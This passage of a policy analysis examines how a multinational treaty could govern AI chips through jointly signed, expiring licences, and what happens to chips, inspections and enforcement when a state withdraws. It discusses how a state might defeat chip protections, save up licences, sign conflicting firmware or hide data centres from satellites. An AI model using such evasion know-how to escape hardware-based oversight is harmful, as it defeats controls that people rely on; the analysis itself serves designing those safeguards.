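They also consider a scheme with no forced updates, in which the first rules are very strict and later ones can only be looser. Owners would install an update only if they wanted the extra freedom. Exit would then hardly affect the chips, because E's chips would keep running under the last rules E had accepted and neither side could switch off the other's. However, the members could never tighten the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they had thought.

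### Who can extend an authorisation

To prevent deadlock, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the current update. The size of that fraction also determines what happens when a state leaves. The table assumes five states, with E's key still on the list.

| Signatures needed to extend | E's chips after it leaves | The others' chips if E refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|
| any one | run indefinitely on E's signature alone | keep running |
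| three | run only if two other states sign | keep running if any three agree |
| four | run only if three other states sign | keep running if all four agree |
| all five | run only if all the others sign | stop |

If one signature is enough, the remaining parties could not correct this later, because E would never install the list that removed its key. A one-signature rule is therefore acceptable only if the members are willing to let any state that leaves keep its chips under the last agreed rules.

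Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want to require every approver's signature, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major power. They think this veto would be more workable if it covered only chips used for research, with baseline rules for chips running existing AI systems. Even then, E could halt AI research in the other four countries indefinitely, unless they gave in or broke open their own chips.

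Under a majority rule, the remaining parties decide, as long as they stay united. This carries a risk when there are few members. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers, any two could make demands of the third by refusing to extend. For five states, a threshold of three or four seems most reasonable. Three allows for more absences, while four makes it harder for E to find enough partners.

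The majority also needs a way to renew its own chips without renewing E's. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, an extension applies to a version of the firmware. If A to D extended the version they were all using, E could copy the extension file and install it too, so the extension would have to specify the chips it covers. The four could sign a single list of permitted serial numbers, and each chip would check that its own number was on it. They would then need an accurate register of which chips were in which country.

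### Timing the lapse

If the others stop signing for E on the day it gives notice, the chips that E renewed that day run the longest. They stop one authorisation lifetime after notice, regardless of the treaty's exit date. The table compares when they stop with the exit date under different notice periods.

| Notice period | One-month lifetime | Three-month lifetime | Twelve-month lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
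| 12 months (Scher and colleagues' draft) | 11 months before exit | 9 months before exit | on exit day |
| 4 months (Finke's proposal) | 3 months before exit | 1 month before exit | 8 months after exit |
| 3 months (the NPT) | 2 months before exit | on exit day | 9 months after exit |
| 1 day (North Korea's claim in 2003) | about 1 month after exit | about 3 months after exit | about 12 months after exit |

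Chips renewed earlier would stop sooner. If each renewal lasts three months and renewals are spread evenly over time, half of E's chips would stop within about six weeks.

If the others stop signing as soon as E gives its twelve months' notice, E will go at least nine months without the use of its chips while still bound by every rule. The others should therefore keep renewing E's chips until exit day, as long as E admits inspectors.

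Sudden exits cause the opposite problem. If E left with one day's notice, its chips could run for about three months while E had no treaty obligations and no inspectors. Frontier training runs have often lasted a few months, so E might be able to finish one. The remaining parties couldn't prevent this by withholding signatures, because they had issued the renewal before they knew E was leaving.

The authorisation lifetime should therefore never be longer than the notice period. Under an NPT-style clause, a three-month lifetime only just meets this test, while a one-month lifetime would leave two months to spare. But monthly renewals would require five governments to meet twelve signing deadlines a year, making a missed signature more likely, and Petrie and Aarne warn that frequent renewal also burdens the chips' operators. They suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which let data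 into a secure facility but not out. This would make frequent renewals easier for the operators but would not help the governments sign on time.

### Whether refusing to sign is a breach

Aarne and Petrie treat a refusal to sign as leverage rather than a breach. No existing treaty gives states this kind of duty, so no court has considered whether refusing would be a breach. That would depend mostly on what the custody treaty said about renewals.

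If the treaty treated each signature as a vote, a state could normally withhold its signature, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. The duty of good faith might rule out some refusals, for example if a state stopped a neighbour's chips to win a trade dispute. But bad faith would be hard to prove, and the chips might be down for months before anyone ruled on it.

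If the treaty instead required members to renew any chip that follows the rules, refusing to renew one would be a breach. This would apply to both sides during the notice period, because E keeps its rights and duties until its exit takes effect. E could not lawfully shut down the others' chips, and the others could not lawfully shut down E's to punish it for leaving. Giving lawful notice is not a breach, so it would not entitle them to suspend the treaty against E.

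The second wording is better for renewals if the treaty lists the conditions. A chip might qualify if inspectors had seen it since its last renewal, it had the latest firmware, and its reported use matched the inspectors' records. If E expelled the inspectors, its chips would no longer qualify, and the others could stop signing at once without arguing about whether E's conduct was serious enough. The parties could still vote on new rules.

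Since a legal duty cannot make E sign, the treaty also needs a renewal threshold that the others can reach without it.

### Licences that count work

An authorisation can also run out after a set amount of work instead of on a set date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a budget of arithmetic operations. The chip would stop or slow down severely once it had used up this budget.

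In Petrie's design, the chip counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. Each licence has a number and allows a set number of cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then records the number, adds the allowed cycles to a meter and counts down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough for about six and a half days of continuous running at 1.8 billion cycles per second.

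A chip that counts cycles can do without a trusted clock, but it needs secure memory to record which licences it has used. Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence permanently used one bit, 100 bits would cover more than eight years of monthly licences but less than two years of weekly ones.

The main weakness for a custody treaty is that the allowance does not run down while a chip is idle, so a state planning to leave could save it up. Suppose E receives enough licences each quarter to run its chips full time, but uses them only 80% of the time. After five quarters it has saved a full quarter of running time for every chip. If it then left with one day's notice, just after receiving its usual licences, its chips could run for about six months instead of three.

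Petrie suggests refusing new licences until the chip attests that it has used the old ones, and Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports on how much each chip has run. The parties could also use the numbering rule as a check. A chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so loading the newest licence invalidates any earlier unused ones. The parties could require each chip to restart, load its newest licence and attest that it has done both before they issue another. In Petrie's basic design, restarting also wipes any allowance left on the meter.

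Petrie also describes a version in which licences cannot be saved up in the same way. Each time the chip starts, it creates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that particular request. The drawback for a custody treaty is that several governments would have to sign promptly whenever a chip restarted, or leave the signing to an automated system they all trusted.

The simplest solution is probably a licence that ends after a set amount of work or on a set date, whichever comes first. The chip would then need a reliable clock, but saved licences would expire too.

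### Two sets of rules at once

Chips can also end up under different rules if states sign conflicting files. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which all the approvers agree on a stricter update after learning of a new risk. One of them, or a small group, then secretly signs an extension of the old version and uses it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they continue under the old rules while everyone else follows the new ones.

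An exit makes this more likely, because E wants to keep the old version running and may still have allies among the remaining parties. The number of allies it needs depends on the signature thresholds. If new rules need *k* of *n* signatures and an extension needs *m*, at least *k* + *m* − *n* states must sign both files. For example, if all five states must sign a rule change but an extension needs only one signature, one state can split the chips by signing both files. If the extension needs three signatures instead, three states must sign both. If rule changes and extensions each need three signatures, only one state has to sign both.

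Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies. The first is to require more signatures for an extension, which is technically simple but gives more power to states that refuse to sign. The second is to have chips attest to which version they run, and the third is rollback protection, which would stop them from later returning to an earlier version. The second and third would not cover chips that a state had reported as lost in transit and moved to a secret site.

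The most ambitious remedy would prevent the double signature itself. Each state would keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor like those on the chips. The processor would number every file it signed and refuse to sign one that conflicted with an earlier file. This could work even if the government wanted to cheat, but only if no copy of the key existed outside the processor. The processor would also have to allow some overlap between versions, because chips cannot all change on the same day, and a dishonest state could exploit that overlap. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

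If prevention fails and each state has its own key, two conflicting files would show which states had signed both. But someone outside E would first have to obtain the file that E's data centres were using.

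## Governed chips left on the departing state's territory

A state that leaves a custody arrangement will usually still have governed chips in its data centres. Control of those chips has four parts, which can belong to different parties. Legal title often belongs to a private company, perhaps a foreign one. Whoever has possession can reach the chips and keep others away. Legal duties about how the chips are used may come from the treaty, national law or a contract. Whether the chips can run depends on the key holders, who sign the renewals.

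Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in E. After E leaves the treaty, the company still owns the chips, and the other states still decide whether to renew them. But E's police can enter the building, and E's obligations have ended.

Ukraine was in a similar position after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil. Its forces guarded them, and in 1993 its parliament declared that Ukraine owned them, although the country had promised a year earlier to give up nuclear weapons. But Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not use the warheads.

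In early 2022, foreign leasing companies owned more than 400 aircraft in Russia, worth about $10 billion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union gave the companies until 28 March to end their leases, but Russia banned the export of the aircraft on 10 March. AerCap, the largest leasing company, got back 22 of the 135 aircraft it had leased to Russian airlines. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that insurers had to pay the leasing companies, which still did not have their aircraft.

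Bermuda, which had many of these aircraft on its register, suspended their airworthiness certificates, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts. Russian airlines kept most of the aircraft flying anyway, using parts from third countries or other aircraft. As long as its protections held, a governed chip without a valid signature would stop or fall back to baseline rules, unlike an aircraft, which can fly without a valid certificate.

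### Six possible outcomes

The table compares what could happen to E's chips. The first three outcomes leave them in place.

| Outcome | What it needs from E | How the others can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running under the last rules | leaves the enclosures alone | inspections, if E still allows them, and reports signed by the chips | nobody can tighten the rules, and E has time to defeat the protections |
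| Chips fall back to baseline rules | leaves the enclosures alone | the same, plus signs of lower power use | the baseline is too generous, or E defeats the protections |
| Chips lapse and lock | leaves the enclosures alone | signs that large sites have stopped using power | E finds partners to sign, or defeats the protections |
| E ships the chips out | access, export permission and a deal with the owners | inspectors match serial numbers on arrival | E refuses, or some chips "go missing" |
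| E destroys the chips under supervision | access and a deal with the owners | inspectors watch and certify the destruction | E refuses, or hides chips beforehand |
| The chips were in a third country from the start | consent when it joins, and nothing when it leaves | the host country admits inspectors | the host takes sides or keeps the chips |

The outcomes that require the least from E when it exits also leave it with the most computing hardware. The exception is keeping the chips abroad, which requires a large concession much earlier.

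### When the chips stay in place

Letting E's chips keep running under the last agreed rules would cause the least disruption, but nobody could then tighten those rules. This outcome depends on the chips' protections, as do baseline rules and a full lapse.

A state that holds the chips has time to try to defeat those protections. E's engineers have to hide such work from inspectors while E is a member, but after it leaves they can do it openly, with a large budget and as many spare chips as they are willing to ruin. Aarne and Petrie think nobody could entirely trust the protections without some inspections.

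The number of chips E must unlock depends on what it wants to do. In Aarne and Petrie's analysis, breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips. Breaking rules on fine-tuning or using existing models could take only a few, and copying a powerful model off protected hardware might take just one. So even if the protections hold on 99% of E's chips, E might still be able to copy a model it had promised to keep on governed hardware.

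It therefore seems safest to treat a lapse as a delay. Ukraine's lack of launch codes gave negotiators time, but the country had one of the main Soviet missile factories and might eventually have gained control of the weapons. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to supply reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine received security assurances that December, and the last warheads left in June 1996.

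The remaining parties could offer E a similar exchange in stages, perhaps renewing some of its chips for civilian work each time it gave up others. But Russia broke its assurances to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014, and any government considering giving up its chips in return for promises will know this.

If E cannot buy new chips, delay would also help because its existing ones become outdated. Shared export controls could slow its purchases, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such controls appear difficult to make robust to a country that later decides to break the agreement. One exporter willing to supply E could undo much of the benefit.

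From outside the country, the remaining parties could check a full lapse more easily than partial limits. A large data centre whose chips had stopped would need much less electricity and cooling, which satellites might detect. If the data centre were still running, the remaining parties could not easily tell permitted work from forbidden work.

Scher and colleagues suggest two hardware controls for parties worried about withdrawal. Mutual kill switches would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's chip clusters. Multilateral licensing would make authorisation expire unless several parties renewed it.

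Licensing seems better, because E could block a kill command but could not stop a licence from expiring. If the others refuse a licence by mistake, they can still issue it later, whereas using a permanent kill switch would destroy equipment worth billions of dollars. Each side might also be tempted to use its kill switch first in a crisis, for fear that the other was about to.

### Removing or destroying the chips

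Scher and colleagues' main draft aims to leave no large group of chips in the country, rather than relying on either control. Article XV(3) requires a departing state, during its notice period, either to move its "covered chip clusters" abroad, under control that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is a connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same duty applies to equipment for making advanced chips.

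Other articles in the draft would help inspectors check this. Each state would keep a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to announce transfers at least 14 days ahead and let inspectors watch them. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and no state could destroy chips without supervision. Otherwise, E could report 10,000 chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site.

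Transporting the chips would be fairly easy. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 100,000 chips in racks would weigh around 1,900 tonnes, or roughly 20 loads for a large cargo aircraft. Getting E to cooperate would be harder. A government that is leaving because it wants more freedom to develop AI will be reluctant to give up its AI hardware.

Where the chips go also matters. If they went to the remaining parties, E's rivals would gain the computing power that E lost and might welcome its exit for that reason. E would probably prefer to destroy the chips, or to store them somewhere neutral and sell them on behalf of their owners.

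Those owners may be private companies, because the draft lets companies keep their data centres and chips if they accept monitoring. E's government would therefore have to make companies export or destroy their property. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take chips for public purposes if it paid compensation, but Article XV does not specify who pays when a state leaves. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for H100s, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. If E had to pay, it would have another reason to refuse, and foreign companies might sue it for expropriation.

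The rule on chip-making equipment would be hardest to apply to the states most important to the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a state that hosted one of these companies left the treaty, dismantling the company's factories there would also cut off the remaining parties' supply, so they would probably look for an exception.

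Removal would also leave small groups of chips behind. Groups of 16 chips or fewer can stay outside monitored sites while the state is a member, as long as nobody combines them. Once the state has left, it could combine them freely. Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low limit for prohibited training runs, and calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach it. If E gathered 63 such groups, or about 1,000 chips, it could reach the same limit in under 12 days. A custody treaty should therefore make a departing state account for its smaller groups too.

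The draft would also limit the problem earlier. The Executive Council would consider the risk of withdrawal before approving any transfer of chip-making equipment, and could cap annual chip production so that no state built up a surplus. These rules seem more promising than removing chips during the notice period, because they work before the state has decided to leave.

### Taking equipment back

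Nuclear suppliers have long tried to keep some rights over what they export. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, if a state breaks the rules of an agency-supported project and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can withdraw the equipment and materials that it or a member supplied, and its board can call for their return. Leaving the agency does not by itself trigger these powers, but under Article XVIII a state that leaves must still honour its project agreements.

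American law goes further. The Atomic Energy Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires most nuclear trading partners to agree to keep safeguards on supplied equipment for as long as they have it, even if the trade agreement ends. They must also agree that the United States may demand the equipment back if they test a nuclear device or end their safeguards agreement with the IAEA, though recognised nuclear-weapon states are exempt from this second condition. A similar exemption in a chip treaty would probably cover the largest AI powers, whose exit would worry the others most.

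Some proposals would require a state to give up nuclear items simply because it withdrew. Ford describes a 2008 paper in which the United States and South Korea wanted any state that left the NPT to eliminate the nuclear items it had acquired as a member or return them to the supplier. The Security Council's 2009 resolution on withdrawal also covered plutonium and enriched uranium that a state had produced with imported technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*.

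For AI chips, the equivalent of that plutonium would be the models a state had trained on them. A state could ship out every chip and keep a copy of every model, and nobody could prove that it had deleted the copies. It would still need some chips to run the models, but far fewer than it needed to train them. A right to recover hardware therefore does little about dangerous models that already exist, which is a reason to stop a state from developing such models while it is still a member.

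Using a right of return can be slow and expensive. Under the US nuclear agreement with India, the side reclaiming items must consult the other before removing anything and consider the need to keep reactors running. It must also pay the items' fair market value and the costs of removal. These terms make the right more acceptable to the buyer. A chip treaty would probably need similar payment terms, but it could not let consultations last for months while E's chips were still running.

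A state can refuse to release equipment held on its territory, as North Korea did. An international consortium called KEDO was building two power reactors there, as promised in the Agreed Framework of 1994. KEDO suspended work in late 2003, with the project about a third complete. North Korea said it would not let KEDO remove its equipment without compensation. When the last workers left in January 2006, construction machinery and vehicles stayed behind. KEDO ended the project that May.

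But North Korea did not get the most valuable equipment. The 1994 deal required it to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it received key nuclear components, and it never did. South Korea's power company, KEPCO, later took over the components that were still outside North Korea in return for paying the costs of closing the project. Chip suppliers could similarly deliver a large order in stages, with an inspection before each stage, to limit how much hardware E had when it left.

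An amicable exit is much easier to arrange. Before Britain left Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, Euratom formally owned civil plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain, although the companies holding it had an unlimited right to use it. When the post-Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, ownership passed to the companies and others with that right. Britain took ownership of Euratom's inspection equipment in the country and agreed to pay for it. Britain's nuclear regulator took over Euratom's inspection work, and the IAEA continued its own under new agreements.

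Nothing had to move because Britain accepted continued inspections and, since it already had nuclear weapons, nobody feared that it was leaving to build them. A custody treaty could similarly let a departing state keep its chips under permanent monitoring, but a state leaving to escape monitoring would not accept those terms.

### Keeping the chips abroad

Scher and colleagues' other option is to put key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. The departing state would use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do, and never physically possess them. This is the only one of the six outcomes that denies E both possession of the chips and time to work on their protections without needing E's cooperation at exit.

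Hosting the chips in a third country would require a great deal of trust at the start. A major power would have to run its most important AI systems in a building that another government could enter. The host might side with one of the parties, bargain over access or simply keep the chips. Russia had kept much of its foreign currency reserves abroad, and in 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of them. Other governments have probably noticed how easily a host can use such assets against their owner.

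Spreading the chips across several hosts would reduce the danger. The IAEA's Statute similarly requires the agency to distribute the nuclear material in its own stores so that no one country or region holds large amounts. But more hosts would mean more governments to persuade and more sites to guard, and any host could also leave the treaty.

The United States and China would probably refuse to keep most of their chips abroad. Smaller members might accept, especially if they already rent computing power from foreign companies. Placing chips in a third country would therefore be most practical for the states whose exit would matter least.

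### What inspectors lose

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors in a member state can visit declared sites, watch transfers and check the chip register. If the Executive Council agrees, they can also inspect a suspected site, and the state must grant access within 24 hours. These rights end when the state leaves, unless a separate agreement continues them. The chips could still sign reports on what they were running, but those reports would pass through E, which could withhold them.

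Withdrawal also ends the state's promise, made as a member, not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct other countries' satellites and similar monitoring. The remaining members would still have satellites, intelligence agencies and informants, but the state could move its chips, cover its cooling equipment and build underground without breaking that promise.

This is serious because enforcement is already weakest at hidden sites, whereas inspectors know about all the other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. In one satellite detection test they cite, a classifier found every data centre in its sample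 above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure depends on this one open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's threshold for prohibited training in about 28 hours. A run 100 times larger would take about four months with the same chips.

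Records of who owns AI chips only partly help in finding them. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings housing only 15% of the 20.2 million, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this research, think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

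In their scheme, inspectors would mainly need to find hidden chips at the start of an agreement, because they would follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Withdrawal would reopen the problem. The other states might know where all of E's chips were on its last day as a member, but a month later the chips could be anywhere in the country.

Governed chips would still need signatures after E moved them. Hiding them would mainly shield E while it tried to defeat their protections, and make it harder for others to find and disable any chips it had unlocked. E could use ungoverned chips immediately.

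Some governed chips might also disappear before E left. Aarne and Petrie use the term "missing chips problem" for cases where a government makes chips vanish and can plausibly blame theft or accident. They suggest verifiably denying operating licences to the missing chips. A custody treaty could require inspectors to count every chip soon after a state gave notice, and to exclude any they could not find from all later licence renewals. This would still work after E had left, as long as the missing chips needed renewals and the other states kept control of the keys.

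E's duty to accept inspections could continue after it leaves the treaty if the duty came from the sale of the chips, as in American nuclear law. E could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did.

### Force against a former member

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let other states stop a departing state that kept its chips and appeared to be building dangerous AI. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XV expressly keeps former members subject to these actions. Article XV(3) also contains an implicit threat, since departing states acknowledge that cooperating over their chips helps the others avoid using Article XII.

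Under the article, a state may act only on credible evidence that another state is developing or deploying superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The Executive Council then reviews the action. A version of the article on the website If Anyone Builds It also requires the council to report to a conference of all the parties.

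Despite these limits, the article could make a lawful exit a pretext for an attack. Leaving the treaty is not itself evidence that E is building superintelligence, but once E has left, there will be no inspectors to confirm that its data centres are harmless, and its refusal to give up its chips will look suspicious. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, although UN inspectors had been working in the country until days before. Other states would probably have worse evidence about a former member's AI programme than the invaders had about Iraq's weapons.

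The safeguards against misuse are also weak. One state can act alone, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out such an attack. If the council decided these cases by consensus, as it does for inspections of suspected sites, either state could block a finding against itself.

Article XII also has a legal problem. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions, but a state that has left is not bound by that promise and keeps its rights under the UN Charter. Even a treaty signed by every other state could not by itself make an attack on that state lawful. The Charter allows force with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from superintelligence could justify acting in self-defence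 before an attack, but many governments reject broad claims of that kind.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules deter dangerous projects and make misuse harder. This argument has some merit, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran was still a party to the NPT and no treaty clause authorised the attack. So leaving Article XII out of the draft would not protect a departing state from force.

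A better solution would be to keep the limits and require stronger evidence. The treaty could specify that neither giving notice nor keeping lapsed chips counts as evidence of a dangerous project. It could also bar Protective Actions against a former member that continued to admit inspectors, unless those inspectors found a violation. Expiring authorisations would also help, because if most of E's chips had stopped, the others would have more time to check their suspicions before acting.

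### Hospitals, firms and foreign customers

The same chips that train AI models may also run software that reads medical scans, detects bank fraud or handles a company's customer service. Some users will be in other countries, because data centres sell computing power across borders. If E's chips lapsed or E had to ship them out, all these users could lose services because of a decision they had no part in.

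Scher and colleagues' draft gives these users little protection. Article XII requires states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Article XV(3) has no exception for chips that serve hospitals. In their notes, they suggest that states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage. That may be true of physical damage, but it seems too optimistic about lost services if hospitals and banks come to depend on AI.

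Under another rule, members would try to keep AI chips in separate facilities from ordinary computer hardware, mainly to make monitoring easier. This separation might also help after a withdrawal, because it would let the remaining parties disable AI chips without stopping the ordinary servers that hold medical records or process payments.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that baseline rules could protect any work on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, as well as specific work that the authorities have already approved, such as running a model they have confirmed to be safe. The approval would be irrevocable, so a hospital could keep using an approved diagnostic model even if E left and every other authorisation expired.

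The second kind suits hospitals better, because it protects a particular service without giving E much freedom to develop new AI. But a model that seemed safe when the parties approved it might later turn out to have dangerous uses, and they could not withdraw the approval. Hospitals would also be stuck with ageing software, since each new version would need approval from states that might no longer be cooperating with E. An approval that expires after a long fixed period, perhaps five years, might be a reasonable compromise.

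Foreign customers need time more than permanent protection, because they can usually move their work to data centres in another country if they know early enough and there is spare capacity. The treaty could require the operators of E's data centres to warn customers as soon as E gave notice of withdrawal, and to let them retrieve their data until the exit date. E's own hospitals and firms may have the same problem if they rent computing power from the remaining parties, who could agree to keep serving them.

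Bystanders also affect how the governments behave. E could run forbidden work in the same buildings as hospital systems, so that shutting down that work would harm patients. Companies in the remaining states that relied on E's data centres might press their governments to keep renewing its chips. Under a 3-of-5 rule, E would need only two of those governments to agree.

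## Whether exit costs deter defection or encourage it

If E left a custody treaty, the remaining parties could let its chips lapse, refuse to sell it new ones, demand that it give up its hardware, and threaten sanctions or force. These measures would be meant to keep E in the treaty and following its rules. But a dissatisfied state can also stay in the treaty and cheat, and a penalty only for leaving makes cheating more attractive by comparison.

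The evidence on this is indirect. It consists of one simple model, research on how states leave treaties and international organisations, and two current cases that resemble parts of the problem: China's response to export controls on AI chips, and Iran's debate about leaving the NPT.

### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie model two major powers or blocs that belong to an agreement on AI. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. If one side discovers that the other has broken it, both drop the restrictions and race. The model has four quantities:

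- **U(C)** is the value of the agreement to a state while both sides keep to it. The model sets this at 1 and measures everything else against it.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. At 1.5, winning is worth one and a half times as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
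- **P(W|D)** is the probability that the state that defects first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the defector has time to build a lead.

A catastrophe and a lost race both have a value of 0, so the expected value of defecting first is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). A state does better to stay in the treaty when this is below 1.

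In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Defecting is then worth 1.35 × P(W|D), so a state gains by defecting only if P(W|D) is above 0.74. It would have to be about three-quarters sure of winning before it cheated. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such confidence very unlikely.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its present position would put it near 1. The 10% risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because respondents allowed for possible international coordination and probably left out wars caused by AI competition.

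The result is sensitive to U(W), the value of winning. Raising U(W) from 1.5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.56, which a state with a modest head start might reach. P(doom) would then have to rise to about a third to bring the threshold back to 0.74.

Aarne and Petrie also state, mistakenly, that staying is always better, whatever the defector's chance of winning, once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). If a defector is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, and their own inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. That holds when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). For a U(W) of 1.5, the correct figure is 33%, not 67%, so the agreement is more stable than they suggest. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, and above that the mistake makes agreements look more stable than they are. If winning is worth 3 and the risk of catastrophe is 40%, their formula implies that nobody would defect, but any state with more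 than a 56% chance of winning would gain by defecting. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 result.

The model also treats losing the race as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall to 0.68.

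Trust matters more than the headline figure implies, because staying is worth 1 only if the other side stays too. Suppose the first defector has a 65% chance of winning and the other values are as before. Defecting first is then worth 0.88, and defecting second is worth only 0.47. A state that thinks the chance of betrayal is above about 23% would do better to defect first, even though both sides would prefer the agreement to last.

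### Why binding rules may be less stable than inspection

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement may be less stable when chips enforce its rules than when they only report what they have done.

If the chips only report, every member still has unrestricted computing power and can respond as soon as it notices another cheating, which keeps a defector's chance of winning, P(W|D), near 0.5. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass its own can gain a lead while other states' chips remain restricted. With the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, defection is worth 0.74 at a 55% chance of winning and 1.08 at an 80% chance. The worst case would be a software flaw that let one state unlock a very large number of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could deter states from signing.

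If an agreement based only on reporting collapses, all the unrestricted computing power immediately becomes available for dangerous work. Aarne and Petrie note that this could raise P(doom), which in their model makes defection less tempting. That is a weak reason to prefer such an agreement, since it depends on governments being frightened by the danger rather than rushing into it. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that binding rules would be better if a few hours of forbidden work could give a state a decisive advantage, because other states could not react in time. In April 2025 they did not find so rapid an advantage plausible, but that judgement depends on the speed of AI progress and may not hold for long.

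For shared custody, the argument applies mainly when every key holder must sign. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a state that has unlocked its own chips can also stop the others from loosening the rules on theirs. Under a 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 rule, the other four can sign looser rules for themselves as soon as they discover the cheating, provided they have prepared an update in advance and trust one another enough to use it. Binding rules would then allow nearly as fast a response as reporting does, and P(W|D) would stay lower.

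### Adding a price for leaving

Aarne and Petrie model only secret violations, so their calculation does not cover a state that leaves openly. The extension below is not theirs, and its numbers are illustrative guesses.

Suppose winning is worth 1.8 to E and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so the expected value of each option is E's chance of winning times 1.62. If E leaves openly, the others start racing at once and E has a 65% chance of winning. Leaving is then worth 1.053, minus any penalty the treaty imposes for it. If E cheats, its secret head start raises its chance of winning to 75%, which is worth 1.215. If there is also a 30% chance that E is caught and given a penalty worth 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.18 and cheating is worth 1.035.

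| Cost of leaving | Expected penalty for cheating | Leave openly | Cheat | Stay and comply | E's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.053 | 1.035 | 1 | leave openly |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.853 | 1.035 | 1 | cheat |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.853 | 0.965 | 1 | stay and comply |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.053 | 0.965 | 1 | leave openly |

When leaving is free, E leaves. At an exit cost of 0.2, it stays in the treaty but cheats. Raising the exit cost further makes no difference, because E is already staying. A heavy penalty for cheating is not enough on its own either, as the last row shows. E stays and complies only if the expected penalty for cheating is above 0.215 and the exit cost is above 0.053. The minimum exit cost is therefore about a quarter of the minimum expected penalty.

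If the parties cannot make both the exit cost and the expected penalty for cheating large enough, they can still influence how the treaty fails. In this example, E prefers leaving to cheating whenever the expected penalty exceeds the exit cost by more than 0.162. The other parties should usually prefer that E leave, because an open exit gives them warning and lets them re-share the key.

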